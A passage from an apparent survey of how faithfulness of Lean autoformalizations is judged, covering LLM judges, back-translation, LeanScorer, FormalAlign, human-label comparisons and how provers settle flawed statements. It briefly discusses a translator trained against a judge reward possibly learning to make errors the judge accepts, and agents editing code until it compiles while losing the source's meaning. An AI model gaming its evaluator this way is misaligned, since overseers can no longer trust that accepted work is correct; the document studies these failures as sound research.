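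A candidate can also differ in meaning from the reference and still be faithful to the source. An exercise in Rudin's textbook is to prove that a lower bound of a non-empty set is at most any upper bound. The reference states this for partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. One candidate states it for linear orders, in which any two elements are comparable, as they are in Rudin's book. The candidate is the closer translation, but it is weaker than the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol still proved the reference from it, by applying the candidate to the truth values "true" and "false" instead of the objects in the exercise. The audit rejected this proof and was right that the statements differ, but a benchmark that relied on its verdict would mark a faithful translation as wrong.

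The two statements also need a common vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another uses a single property, "passed some exam", and a third introduces grades. All three can be correct, but proving them equivalent requires extra assumptions about how their symbols are related. In Lean, Mathlib mostly solves this problem by providing shared definitions for both statements. When a candidate comes with its own definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups, someone must prove that they agree with the trusted statement's definitions.

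Every method here also inherits mistakes in the reference, but the greatest limitation is that most new mathematics has no reference at all. ShadowBench, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, relies less on a single trusted statement. For each problem, a language model drafts several auxiliary statements and experts review them. A candidate gets full credit only if it implies each of them and they jointly imply it. The drawback is that experts have to review a new set of statements for every problem. For a new theorem, an author can also write a reference before anyone attempts the proof, as some large Lean projects do for their main results. But that reference is also a translation, and someone has to check it against the source without a trusted formal statement to compare it with.

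## Language-model judges and back-translation

An author who has no trusted formal statement can still compare a candidate with its source. This requires reading ordinary language, so automatic methods use a language model as the judge. The best judge Chen and colleagues tested was right 85.8 percent of the time. The designs below differ in what the model sees and in how its answers become a verdict.

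### Direct comparison

In the simplest design, a language model receives the source and the Lean statement in one request and judges whether they make the same claim. In Mei and Douglas's direct check, the judge answers "faithful", "divergent" or "uncertain", and must explain the problem unless it answers "faithful".

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, print a problem that shows what the judge has to notice. Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms of a sequence a₁, a₂, ..., and 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1 for every n. The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. The translation model Kimina produced two faulty versions:

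- One version includes the conclusion among its hypotheses, so its proof is immediate.
- The other sums over `Finset.range n`, which contains the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so Sₙ becomes a₀ + ... + aₙ₋₁. This makes the statement false. If a₀ = 0, the equation gives a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1/2 and a₃ = 7/6, and the differences are 1/2 and 2/3.

A judge can find the extra hypothesis by comparing the code with the text, but finding the wrong sum requires knowledge of where `Finset.range` starts. The source also makes the wrong sum easier to miss, because reading "the first n terms" biases the judge toward interpreting the code the same way.

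### Back-translation

Back-translation hides the source from the model that reads the code. Mei and Douglas do it in three steps:

1. A translator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the Lean statement and every definition it involves, without comments.
2. The translator describes the statement in English, listing its variables, constraints and symbols separately.
3. A judge, GPT-5.5, compares this description with the source. It also receives a list of conditions that the source states elsewhere.

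With type annotations left out, their gamma-function identity, Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), translates as follows:

| Lean | English |
|---|---|
| `s : ℂ` | Let s be a complex number. |
| `∀ m : ℤ, s ≠ m` | Suppose s is not an integer. |
| `Gamma s * Gamma (1 - s) = π / sin (π * s)` | Then Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs). |

The source also excludes the integers, so the judge should answer "faithful". If the Lean version had lacked that condition, it would still be true. Mathlib sets Γ to 0 at 0, −1, −2 and so on, and sets division by zero to 0, so both sides would be 0 at every integer. A search for counterexamples therefore could not expose the omission. But the back-translation would begin "for every complex number s", and the judge could notice that the source's claim is narrower.

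The comment above this theorem in Mei and Douglas's file contains the formula, describes the statement as faithful to the source and marks it "verified". A translator that saw the comment could copy the formula from it, even if the code below it differed. Names can also reveal the intended meaning. Kevin Buzzard's miswritten version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zero but is named `FermatsLastTheorem`, so a model that recognizes the name may write "positive integers" from memory. A neutral name such as `X` removes that hint.

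The translator needs the definitions for the opposite reason. The earlier file defines `GoldbachConjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2, but a translator given only the name will probably describe Goldbach's conjecture instead.

The English description can also hide an error. "For all natural numbers a, b and c" correctly translates Buzzard's code, but a judge who starts the natural numbers at 1 will think it matches the source. The translator has to add "including zero" to make the error visible.

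### Scoring the parts separately

A judge that gives one verdict on a long statement can overlook a missing clause. LeanScorer, which Yu and colleagues developed, therefore has one model split the source into premises and conclusions. Another model compares each part with the Lean code and grades it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. A formula combines the grades into a score from 0 to 1:

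- If every part matches perfectly, the score is 1.
- If any part has a major inconsistency, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score falls as minor inconsistencies accumulate.

The user chooses LeanScorer's acceptance threshold, which was 0.6 in tests. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) reports that LeanScorer agreed with human reviewers better than a plain judge did using the same model.

Minor inconsistencies include details such as an omitted domain. Treating that omission as minor is risky in Lean, where (√x)² = x is false without the assumption x ≥ 0.

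LeanScorer also takes its list of parts from the source, so a hypothesis added in the formal statement has no entry on it. In the version of the sequence problem that assumes its own conclusion, every part of the source has a counterpart in the code. Yu and colleagues report a similar failure, in which some statements whose conclusion was just `True` passed because all the source's conditions and conclusions appeared somewhere in the code.

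### Trained alignment models

Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *FormalAlign*, trained a small language model specifically to score pairs of English and Lean statements. The model learned to predict the Lean text from the English. It also learned to give matching statements similar internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, and mismatched statements dissimilar ones. For a new pair, it computes

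score = (certainty + similarity) / 2.

Certainty is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token (a short piece of text) of the Lean statement, given the English. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two representations. Lu and colleagues accepted pairs that scored above 0.7.

This method takes little compute, but averaging can hide a local error. Suppose a statement has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, so certainty is 0.90. If one wrong symbol lowers the probability of its token to 0.01, certainty is still 0.86.

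To test the model, Lu and colleagues edited statements mechanically to make them unfaithful, for example by changing a constant, an exponent or a variable's type. One edit adds a variable that the theorem never uses. This leaves the claim unchanged, so the model gets credit for rejecting a faithful statement.

Mei and Douglas found that raising FormalAlign's acceptance threshold made it accept fewer statements but did not consistently lower the share of errors among those it accepted. The released version does not receive the definitions a statement depends on.

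### Requiring several models to agree

A panel of language-model judges accepts a statement only if every judge does. *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier training method that combined a unanimous vote of language models with validation by Lean experts. Users often choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes.

Requiring every judge to approve a statement increases the number of faithful statements rejected. If each of three judges wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful statements, independently of the others, the panel rejects about 27 percent of them.

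Mei and Douglas require both the direct check and back-translation to return "faithful". A Google model does the translation, but GPT-5.5 gives the final verdict in both checks, so an error in how it interprets the source can affect both.

### Typical failures

Language-model judges tend to fill in missing context with assumptions. Feng and colleagues assembled 85 pairs of statements that nobody can judge without knowing the source's conventions, such as whether a textbook's F stands for the complex numbers only. Without that context, GPT-6 Astra recognized only 28.2 percent of the pairs as undecidable. It gave a definite verdict on 52 of the 85 in all three runs, although it always judged correctly when the researchers spelled out either reading.

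The same tendency affects how judges interpret Lean terms. Wang and colleagues list three related failures: a judge overlooks conditions inside a Lean definition, gives a Lean term its more familiar mathematical meaning, or makes up an explanation of the term. A judge that takes Lean's `Ideal` to mean a two-sided ideal would accept the false version of Herstein's exercise about matrices.

Language-model judges can also miss errors that arise because Lean assigns values to undefined expressions. Mei and Douglas planted 20 errors involving functions at points where they are undefined, and Claude Opus 4.6, used as a direct judge, missed seven.

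A model that reviews its own translation may repeat the misinterpretation that caused the error. If it wrote `ℕ` on the false assumption that Lean's natural numbers start at 1, it will approve `ℕ` for the same reason. Self-review may also become superficial if training rewards only the final statement. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to criticize and revise its own statements, they therefore rewarded accurate criticism separately.

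Judges also reject faithful statements, especially when the encoding is unfamiliar. In *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026), LeanScorer rejected 18.6 percent of a group of statements labeled by consensus as equivalent to a trusted reference. Variable names may also affect the verdict. Mei and Douglas's back-translation check flagged 9 of 40 library statements, and 12 of the same 40 after they renamed the bound variables. Renaming bound variables doesn't change what a statement means, so at least three verdicts changed because of the names or by chance.

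False rejections do further damage when a model keeps revising a statement until every check accepts it. Xu and colleagues prove that a correct first draft can end up wrong in such a loop only if some check rejects it. After that rejection, the model revises a statement that was already correct, and the checks may miss the error it introduces.

### Remedies

One remedy is to show the judge what each Lean term means. In AriaScorer, the checker that Wang and colleagues built on LeanScorer, a program extracts every term in the statement and retrieves its type, definition and an English description. The judge receives this information when it grades each part. Wang and colleagues write that this helps it detect arguments in the wrong order and unintended type conversions.

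Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, address the problem of averages. Their system checks the steps of ordinary proofs by translating them into Lean, and it first scores each translation:

faithfulness = √(P × C) × H.

P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, and C measures how well it preserves the conclusion. H is the average of five grades: whether the Lean statement covers the same step, has the same objects, keeps the direction of implications and the order of quantifiers, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their roles, and makes a real mathematical claim rather than being an empty wrapper. A statement with reversed quantifiers could get 0 for direction and 1 for everything else, which gives H = 0.8. The checker would still reject it, because direction, logical roles and the conclusion must each reach the threshold.

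With this screening, the full system using GPT-5.4 found the first error in a proof, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4 percent of cases. Relaxing the screening let through more Lean proofs of wrong statements and lowered the figure to 70.9 percent, slightly below the 72.3 percent that GPT-5.4 achieved without Lean.

The FaithSieve judge also works from a checklist of eight faults, including missing assumptions, wrong objects and swapped roles. These categories are general and do not mention Lean's conventions. A checklist for Lean could add questions based on known errors:

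| Question about the code | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Does any subtraction or division use natural numbers? | t² − 12t becomes 0 for every t from 1 to 6. |
| Does the statement cover points where a function is undefined? | The gamma identity includes the integers. |
| Do sums start where the source starts them? | Sₙ begins with a₀ instead of a₁. |
| Does any hypothesis contain the conclusion? | The sequence is arithmetic by assumption. |
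| Does each library term mean what the source means? | `Ideal` means a left ideal. |

A checklist helps only with errors that someone thought to list. Feng and colleagues propose a more open-ended method, in which the judge links each phrase of the source to the Lean code that expresses it and labels each link faithful or unfaithful. If the code omits a condition, the link for that phrase has no Lean code, while an added hypothesis gets a link with no source phrase. The statement counts as unfaithful if any link is unfaithful. Unlike LeanScorer, this method can record material that appears only in the code, and a person can see which phrase led to the verdict.

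Four experts spent about eight person-months creating 4,982 such links for 460 pairs of statements. The eight models that Feng and colleagues tested left roughly 60 percent of the links unmatched. When the strongest models missed a defect, it was usually because they had not linked the relevant passages, rather than because they had mislabeled a link. When a statement had two defects, GPT-6 Astra found exactly one in 68 percent of cases. If finding one defect had no effect on finding the other, the figure would have been 48 percent. The model may stop looking after finding one defect. One defect is enough to reject a statement, but repairing only that defect leaves the statement unfaithful.

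### Does a judge only move the problem?

Back-translation checks a translation from English to Lean by relying on another unchecked translation, from Lean to English. A direct judge also has to interpret the code, even if it never writes its interpretation down. Mohammad and Sheikh instead have a model write claims that should or should not follow from the source, then use Lean to test which of them follow from the candidate. These tests are mechanical, but the method has the same difficulty because a model first has to translate the claims into Lean.

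The usual reply is that a back-translation can hide a mistake only by making a second mistake that exactly cancels the first, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. If the Lean statement wrongly allows zero, most errors in translating it back would create some other mismatch with the source, which the judge would still flag.

This reply assumes that the second mistake is random. Language models learn from much of the same mathematical writing, so they probably misread code in the same direction, toward the textbook meaning. Such misreadings make a back-translation match the source.

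Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of unfaithful statements. Out of 1,000 such statements, 100 get past the first judge. If the judges' errors are independent, about 10 of those also get past the second. But if the second judge misses 80 of the same 100, those 80 get past both, even though its overall miss rate is still 10 percent.

Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Let w be the share of problems for which the existing checks let a wrong statement through, and let m be the fraction of those statements that a new check misses. With the same sequence of candidates, a wrong statement still gets through on at least m × w of the problems. The value of a second judge therefore depends on how well it catches the first judge's mistakes, which its overall accuracy does not measure.

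Models from different families can miss the same error. The contradictory statement about Fresnel zeros passed LeanScorer, FormalAlign, direct judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, and back-translation by a Google model. This single case doesn't show how common such agreement is. Asking the same model again also leaves many errors undetected. On average across Feng and colleagues' eight models, nearly two thirds of the defects went unnoticed in all three runs.

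A check that does not interpret English can add more than another good judge, even if it finds few errors overall. In the Fresnel case, only Mei and Douglas's vacuity check flagged a problem.

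## Measuring evaluators against human judgment

An evaluator is any method that accepts or rejects formal statements, such as a judge, a mechanical check or a combination of several. To measure one, researchers ask people to label a sample of statements as faithful or unfaithful and compare the two sets of verdicts. In one such test, Zhang and colleagues compared an evaluator with human reviewers on 59 translations:

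| | Reviewers: faithful | Reviewers: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 44 | 2 |
| Evaluator rejects | 3 | 10 |

The evaluator's precision, the share of accepted statements that are faithful, is 44 of 46, or 95.7 percent, so its accepted-error rate is 4.3 percent. Its recall, the share of faithful statements accepted, is 44 of 47, or 93.6 percent. It agreed with the reviewers on 54 of the 59 translations, or 91.5 percent.

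### Libraries, benchmarks and training rewards

For a library, the accepted-error rate matters most. Other theorems will build on a wrong statement, while a wrongly rejected one costs only a second look. ConsistencyCheck, the set of 859 expert-labeled statements from miniF2F and ProofNet that Chen and colleagues built, shows that the most accurate judge need not be the best by this measure:

| Judge | Accuracy | Accepted-error rate | Recall |
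|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.8% | 15.6% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 14.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 11.1% | 82.9% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 19.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 15.3% | 79.0% |
| QwQ | 77.9% | 24.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.2% | 24.3% | 93.3% |

Gemini was right most often, but GPT-5 let through fewer errors because it was stricter. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted everything would be right roughly 74 percent of the time, given the error rates that Chen and colleagues report for the two benchmarks.

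A benchmark for translation systems needs a good estimate of how many translations are faithful, so an evaluator's individual mistakes do little harm if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. When Chen and colleagues tested their own translation model, the Qwen judge rated 87.7 percent of its miniF2F translations and 65.6 percent of its ProofNet translations faithful. Human annotators rated 86.1 percent and 69.4 percent faithful.

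An evaluator's mistakes do not always cancel out. In 2025, Yousefzadeh and Cao rechecked Herald, a translation model whose developers had reported 97 percent accuracy on miniF2F using back-translation and a language-model judge. They reproduced the 97 percent with the same method, but when they read the translations themselves, they found only 67 percent correct. At least 30 of every 97 accepted translations, or about 31 percent, were therefore wrong.

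When an evaluator is used as a training reward, an accepted-error rate measured before training may no longer hold afterward, because the translator can learn to make the errors that the evaluator accepts. Chen and colleagues used CriticLean-14B as part of their reward. After training, CriticLean accepted 92.2 percent of the model's miniF2F translations, 6 points more than the human annotators did. The gap could mean that the model learned to exploit the judge. But CriticLean also gave a competing model a higher score than Qwen did, and on ProofNet it matched the human figure exactly.

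### How much compiling output is faithful

Zhang and colleagues tested eight systems on the 227 textbook statements of *Beyond Compilation*, which have no reference statements. Seven had one attempt at each statement. The eighth, the researchers' own agent, ran on GPT-5.2 and could look up names in Mathlib, request a draft from Herald and compile its code. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

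| System | Compiled | Accepted | Difference (points) | Part due to translation errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
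| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |

The last column separates mistakes by the systems from mistakes by the judges. For the agent, three reviewers who could not see the judges' grades read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the criterion. The majority found 54 unfaithful, accounting for 23.8 of the 29.5 points, and the other 13 faithful.

For the other systems, two newer models did this work: Claude Opus 5.5 classified each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the result. On 69 rejections that people had already labeled, this procedure found 47 of the 57 unfaithful translations. It also flagged 4 of the 12 translations that the human majority had called faithful, and Lean confirmed that 2 of those 4 did contain errors. The figures for these systems are therefore less certain than the agent's.

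The agent has the largest difference between compiled and accepted translations, but also by far the most accepted translations. GPT-5.2 without tools had a small difference mainly because only 54 of its translations compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. With compiler feedback as its only tool, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, but the number that compiled and failed the criterion rose from 9 to 76. Averaged over the tool combinations, feedback added 49.3 percentage points to the compile rate, and 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the criterion.

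When an agent keeps editing its code until Lean accepts it, the code can lose the meaning of the source statement. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83 percent of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5 percent of those that took 19 to 24. Difficult statements probably account for some of this drop.

One of the agent's errors concerns a complex function g on a connected open region Z. The source says that g has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold:

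1. g is never zero on Z.
2. g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0.

The Lean version of the second condition requires only that some loop through each value of g can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at that value always can, so every g satisfies the condition. Both judges graded the formal statement 4. It is false, since g(z) = z on the plane without 0 satisfies both conditions but has no logarithm.

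The gap also appears in translations of entire textbooks. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, a DeepSeek judge compared the output of three systems with the original text and rated 54, 73 and 82 percent of the statements faithful.

### Acceptances are more reliable than rejections

An expert reviewed a random sample of the agent's translations and confirmed 67 of the 70 that both judges had accepted, a precision of 95.7 percent. Precision was also 95.7 percent in the test of 59 translations at the start of this section. That test used a different system, Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic.

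The agreement on 54 of 59 translations slightly overstates how well the judges did, because six of the translations did not compile and so failed automatically. On the 53 that compiled, the judges and the human majority agreed 48 times. The judges rejected seven of these 53, and the majority agreed with only four of those rejections. LeanScorer, which grades the parts of a statement separately, agreed with the majority on only 45 of the same 59 translations, mostly because it rejected more of the faithful ones.

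An earlier audit could not have revealed this asymmetry. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), a Lean expert who could see the judges' scores checked 138 translations that the judges had accepted and found three unfaithful. The expert checked no rejected translations, so the audit measures precision but not recall.

### Rejecting the work of better translators

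Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are both newer than GPT-5.2, and used GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Each model had one attempt at each statement and no tools. Astra's code compiled for 94.3 percent of the statements and Opus's for 96.0 percent. For each model, GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83.3 percent of all the statements. It rejected 25 of Astra's translations that compiled and 29 of Opus's.

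The same two-model review classified only 4 of these 54 as translation errors, 1 by Astra and 3 by Opus. In the clearest error, Opus's statement was supposed to count the group structures on a set of n elements, treating isomorphic groups as the same. Its code made Lean compare them all using one default multiplication, so the statement implies that there is always exactly one, but there are two for n = 4.

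The review attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to the judge, 11 to defective source statements and 7 to both. In one case, the source states that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff (any two distinct points have disjoint neighborhoods), but the Hausdorff space should be Y. Both models translated the sentence as written, in essentially the same way. GPT-5.2 gave Opus's translation a 10 and Astra's a 4, on the grounds that the wrong space was Hausdorff.

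Opus was reviewing its own translations in the first stage, so its verdicts need outside support, and Lean provides some. For nine pairs in which GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, Lean proved the two statements equivalent. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 graded one 10 and the other 2. GPT-5.2 was therefore inconsistent, though the proofs don't show which of its two verdicts was right. The review also covered only rejected translations, so the newer models' overall error rates remain unknown.

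### Why rejections lose their value

A judge can become less useful without getting any worse at judging. Suppose it rejects 90 percent of unfaithful statements and 10 percent of faithful ones, and two translators each give it 1,000 statements:

| | 40% unfaithful | 2% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful statements rejected | 360 of 400 | 18 of 20 |
| Faithful statements rejected | 60 of 600 | 98 of 980 |
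| Share of rejections that are right | 360/420 = 86% | 18/116 = 16% |
| Accepted-error rate | 40/580 = 7% | 2/884 = 0.2% |

For the better translator, most rejections are false alarms, simply because there are so many faithful statements to reject by mistake. Its accepted statements, on the other hand, are more trustworthy. In general, if e is the share of unfaithful statements, m the share of those that the judge accepts and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects, then the share of rejections that are right is

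e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

With m = f = 10 percent, this falls below one half once fewer than 10 percent of the statements are unfaithful.

One of the checks Xu and colleagues use detected 54 percent of the errors of meaning in a ProofNet sample, but it also flagged 17 percent of the correct translations. At those rates, if one translation in ten were unfaithful, about three quarters of the translations it flagged would be correct.

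The base rate explains much of the results for Astra and Opus, but perhaps not all. Among translations that compiled and had no translation error, GPT-5.2 rejected at least 11 percent of those from each newer model and an estimated 8 percent of those from the older agent. The review found that 20 of the mistaken rejections involved correct but unusual encodings, which the newer models may use more often.

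Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies, without much success:

- Requiring Claude Sonnet 5 to reject a translation as well kept all four real errors but also 29 false alarms.
- Asking GPT-5.2 five more times left 37 of the 50 mistaken rejections in place, and a majority of the new grades accepted two of the four real errors.
- Giving the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions did not help. The two-judge criterion had rejected 16 translations by the agent and Aristotle that the human majority considered faithful. On regrading, GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of them with or without the definitions.

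The last result is evidence against the common advice to show judges what each library term means, at least for reducing false alarms.

A low benchmark score can therefore reflect the judge's mistakes more than the translator's. Errors that the review identified account for less than half a point of the 11.0-point difference between Astra's compiled and accepted translations. The ranking of systems can still be correct if the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for all of them.

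### Single judges and combined checks

Mei and Douglas compared evaluators by accepted-error rate. Their own method accepts a statement only if it passes a direct judge, back-translation, a numerical check and a vacuity check, so far as each applies. The table also gives the price, which is the share of statements labeled correct that each evaluator flags:

| Evaluator | Special functions: accepted errors / correct flagged | *Beyond Compilation*: accepted errors / correct flagged | ProofNet: accepted errors / correct flagged |
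|---|---|---|---|
| combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |
| FormalAlign | 42.1% / 75.8% | 35.3% / 63.3% | 80.0% / 97.5% |

The combined method has the lowest accepted-error rate on all three datasets, but one of them, the special-functions set, favors it. That set comes from Mei and Douglas's own formalization project. Of its 289 incorrect statements, 100 are errors the project had already corrected, and the numerical or vacuity check had found 76 of those.

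The labels Mei and Douglas used for *Beyond Compilation* come from an earlier release of 400 statements and depend on GPT-5.2's grades, not on human reviewers. The 1.9 percent figure therefore measures agreement with another language model. It represents three accepted statements, two of which Mei and Douglas would relabel as correct after expert review.

ProofNet is the fairest of the three because its labels come from the *Ground False* audit, which included human review. GPT-5.5 alone missed 26 of the 204 unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 13 of the 163 faithful ones. The combined method missed 14 and wrongly flagged 24. For a library, catching 12 more errors is worth 11 more false alarms.

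Most of that improvement seems to come from back-translation. In ProofNet, the numerical and vacuity checks caught only three unfaithful statements that the language-model checks had missed. But ProofNet has no proofs, so the strongest part of the vacuity check could not run.

The mechanical checks were more useful in *Beyond Compilation*, where they exposed defects in statements labeled correct. Experts confirmed 61 such defects among the combined method's flags and dismissed 35 flags as false alarms. Only 18 of the 61 defects were translation errors; the other 43 were in the source.

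The method's false-positive rate depends on what the flags are for. Someone who wants a library of true theorems will want to know about all 61 defects, and for that purpose the method wrongly flagged about 19 percent of the sound statements. Someone checking only whether the Lean code matches its source may also count flags on faithful translations of bad sources as mistakes, which raises the rate to around a third.

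The combined checks cost about 30 cents per statement in model fees, compared with 4 cents for GPT-5.5 as a direct judge. Giving GPT-5.5 sixteen statements at a time lowered the cost to about 1 cent, but its accepted-error rate on ProofNet rose from 14.8 to 19.6 percent.

### When two judges give different scores

Judges agree more when they have a trusted statement to compare with. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller gpt-oss-120b assessed 9,022 translations. They agreed on 94.0 percent of decisions when checking translations against the project's own Lean statements, but on 83.2 percent when checking them against the source text. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 30.0 percent of the translations as matching the source and gpt-oss-120b accepted 22.7 percent, though both ranked the translation models in the same order.

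The choice of judge can also change how models rank. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) had five models translate 200 university physics problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 76.5 percent of GPT-5.1's translations preserved the logic of the source, while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged that only 28 percent did. Both judges ranked GPT-5.1 first. But GPT-OSS-20B ranked second under GPT-4.1-mini, with 73.0 percent, and fourth under Qwen, with 12.5 percent. Kimina ranked last under GPT-4.1-mini and second under Qwen. The Qwen judge is small, so its scores may be a poor guide to those of stronger judges.

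### What the human labels are worth

All these measurements treat human verdicts as correct, but people also disagree with each other. Three reviewers assessed Aristotle's translations, and any two of them agreed on 75.9 to 91.1 percent of the translations, depending on the pair. When two reviewers agreed, the language-model criterion matched them 92.7 to 96.0 percent of the time, and the third reviewer matched them 80.0 to 97.6 percent of the time. On this sample, the criterion was about as good as one more reviewer.

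That comparison leaves out the translations on which the two reviewers disagreed, which are probably the hardest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for software tasks, warns that combining the labels of people who disagree can make a judge appear to match or surpass humans. The results in *Beyond Compilation* also depend on how labels are combined. By majority vote, reviewers judged 44 of the 46 accepted Aristotle translations faithful. All three reviewers scored 44 of the 46, and they unanimously judged only 32 of those faithful.

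Reviewers agreed even less on rejected translations. On the 69 used to test the two-model review, pairs of reviewers agreed 69.6 to 74.6 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement scores were only 0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. One exercise is to prove that the map x ↦ (x, 1) from a group G to G × H is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication and never sends two different elements to the same element. The Lean version only requires a proof that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both judges gave this version 10, and the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6.

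In other cases, a reviewer missed something. One source considers a non-empty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses, "i.e., a matrix group", and states that it contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses but not the conclusion. One reviewer gave the translation 10, and the others gave it 5 and 2.

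The majority can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to show that it had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One is false because it omits the hypothesis a ≤ b. Another compares a group with the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, but these do not form a group because 0 has no inverse, so no group can be isomorphic to them.

The third is about an infinite series. Its Lean hypothesis uses `HasSum`, which for real numbers implies absolute convergence, but the source does not assume this. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, which is one of the 44 successes in the table at the start of this section. Correcting that label lowers the criterion's precision from 95.7 to 93.5 percent.

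Researchers have changed 102 labels in ProofNetVerif and found two defects that the *Ground False* audit of ProofNet had missed. In a sample as small as 46, one or two changed labels can shift a result by as much as the difference between two good evaluators. Even before any labels are corrected, the 95 percent confidence interval for 44 out of 46 runs from 85.5 to 98.8 percent.

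## What happens when AI provers meet flawed statements

Even a careful evaluator leaves some unfaithful statements in a collection. A prover run on that collection mostly settles the easy statements, so if unfaithful ones tend to be easy, they make up a larger share of what it settles than of the whole collection.

### The selection argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Most of the problems, as intended, are too hard for the prover.
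2. A flaw often makes a statement easier to settle.
3. A prover stops at any proof the kernel accepts, whether or not that proof has anything to do with the intended problem.

Suppose a prover attempts 1,000 hard conjectures, of which 30 are flawed, and settles 80 percent of the flawed ones (24) and 1 percent of the other 970 (about 10). Although only 3 percent of the conjectures are flawed, about 71 percent of the prover's successes (24 of 34) are spurious, meaning that they settle a flawed statement and leave the intended problem open.

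In general, if e is the share of flawed statements, a the share of those that the prover settles, and b the share of sound statements that it settles, the spurious share of its successes is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

With e = 3 percent and a = 80 percent, the result depends heavily on b:

| Sound statements settled | Spurious share of successes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 3% | 45% |
| 20% | 11% |

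The effect is therefore worst on problems at the edge of a prover's ability, which still include open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and the others solved none. A single flawed statement could have accounted for half of Astra's score.

The figure of 3 percent for flawed statements is also a reasonable guess. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalizations in a collection that now has 7,559 statements. That is 3.8 percent, though it counts errors already fixed, not those that remain.

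The 80 percent is harder to defend. An audit of 100 statements from the same collection, all of them solved problems or supporting facts, found at least 14 unfaithful. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than the source. When a prover may also refute a statement, as is usual for open conjectures, the four unprovable ones might be easy successes too, but AlphaProof refuted none of the 100 in any run.

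If the prover in the example settled half of the flawed statements, 15 of its roughly 25 successes would be spurious. If it settled only 3 in 14 of them, about 6 of 16 successes would be spurious. Even then, a statement it settled would be over ten times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random.

### Results on open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a large number of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom's website catalogs over 1,200 of them. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site then listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that its own checks passed 212 answers and that mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200:

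| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| wrong | 137 |
| correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| correct for the intended problem | 13 |

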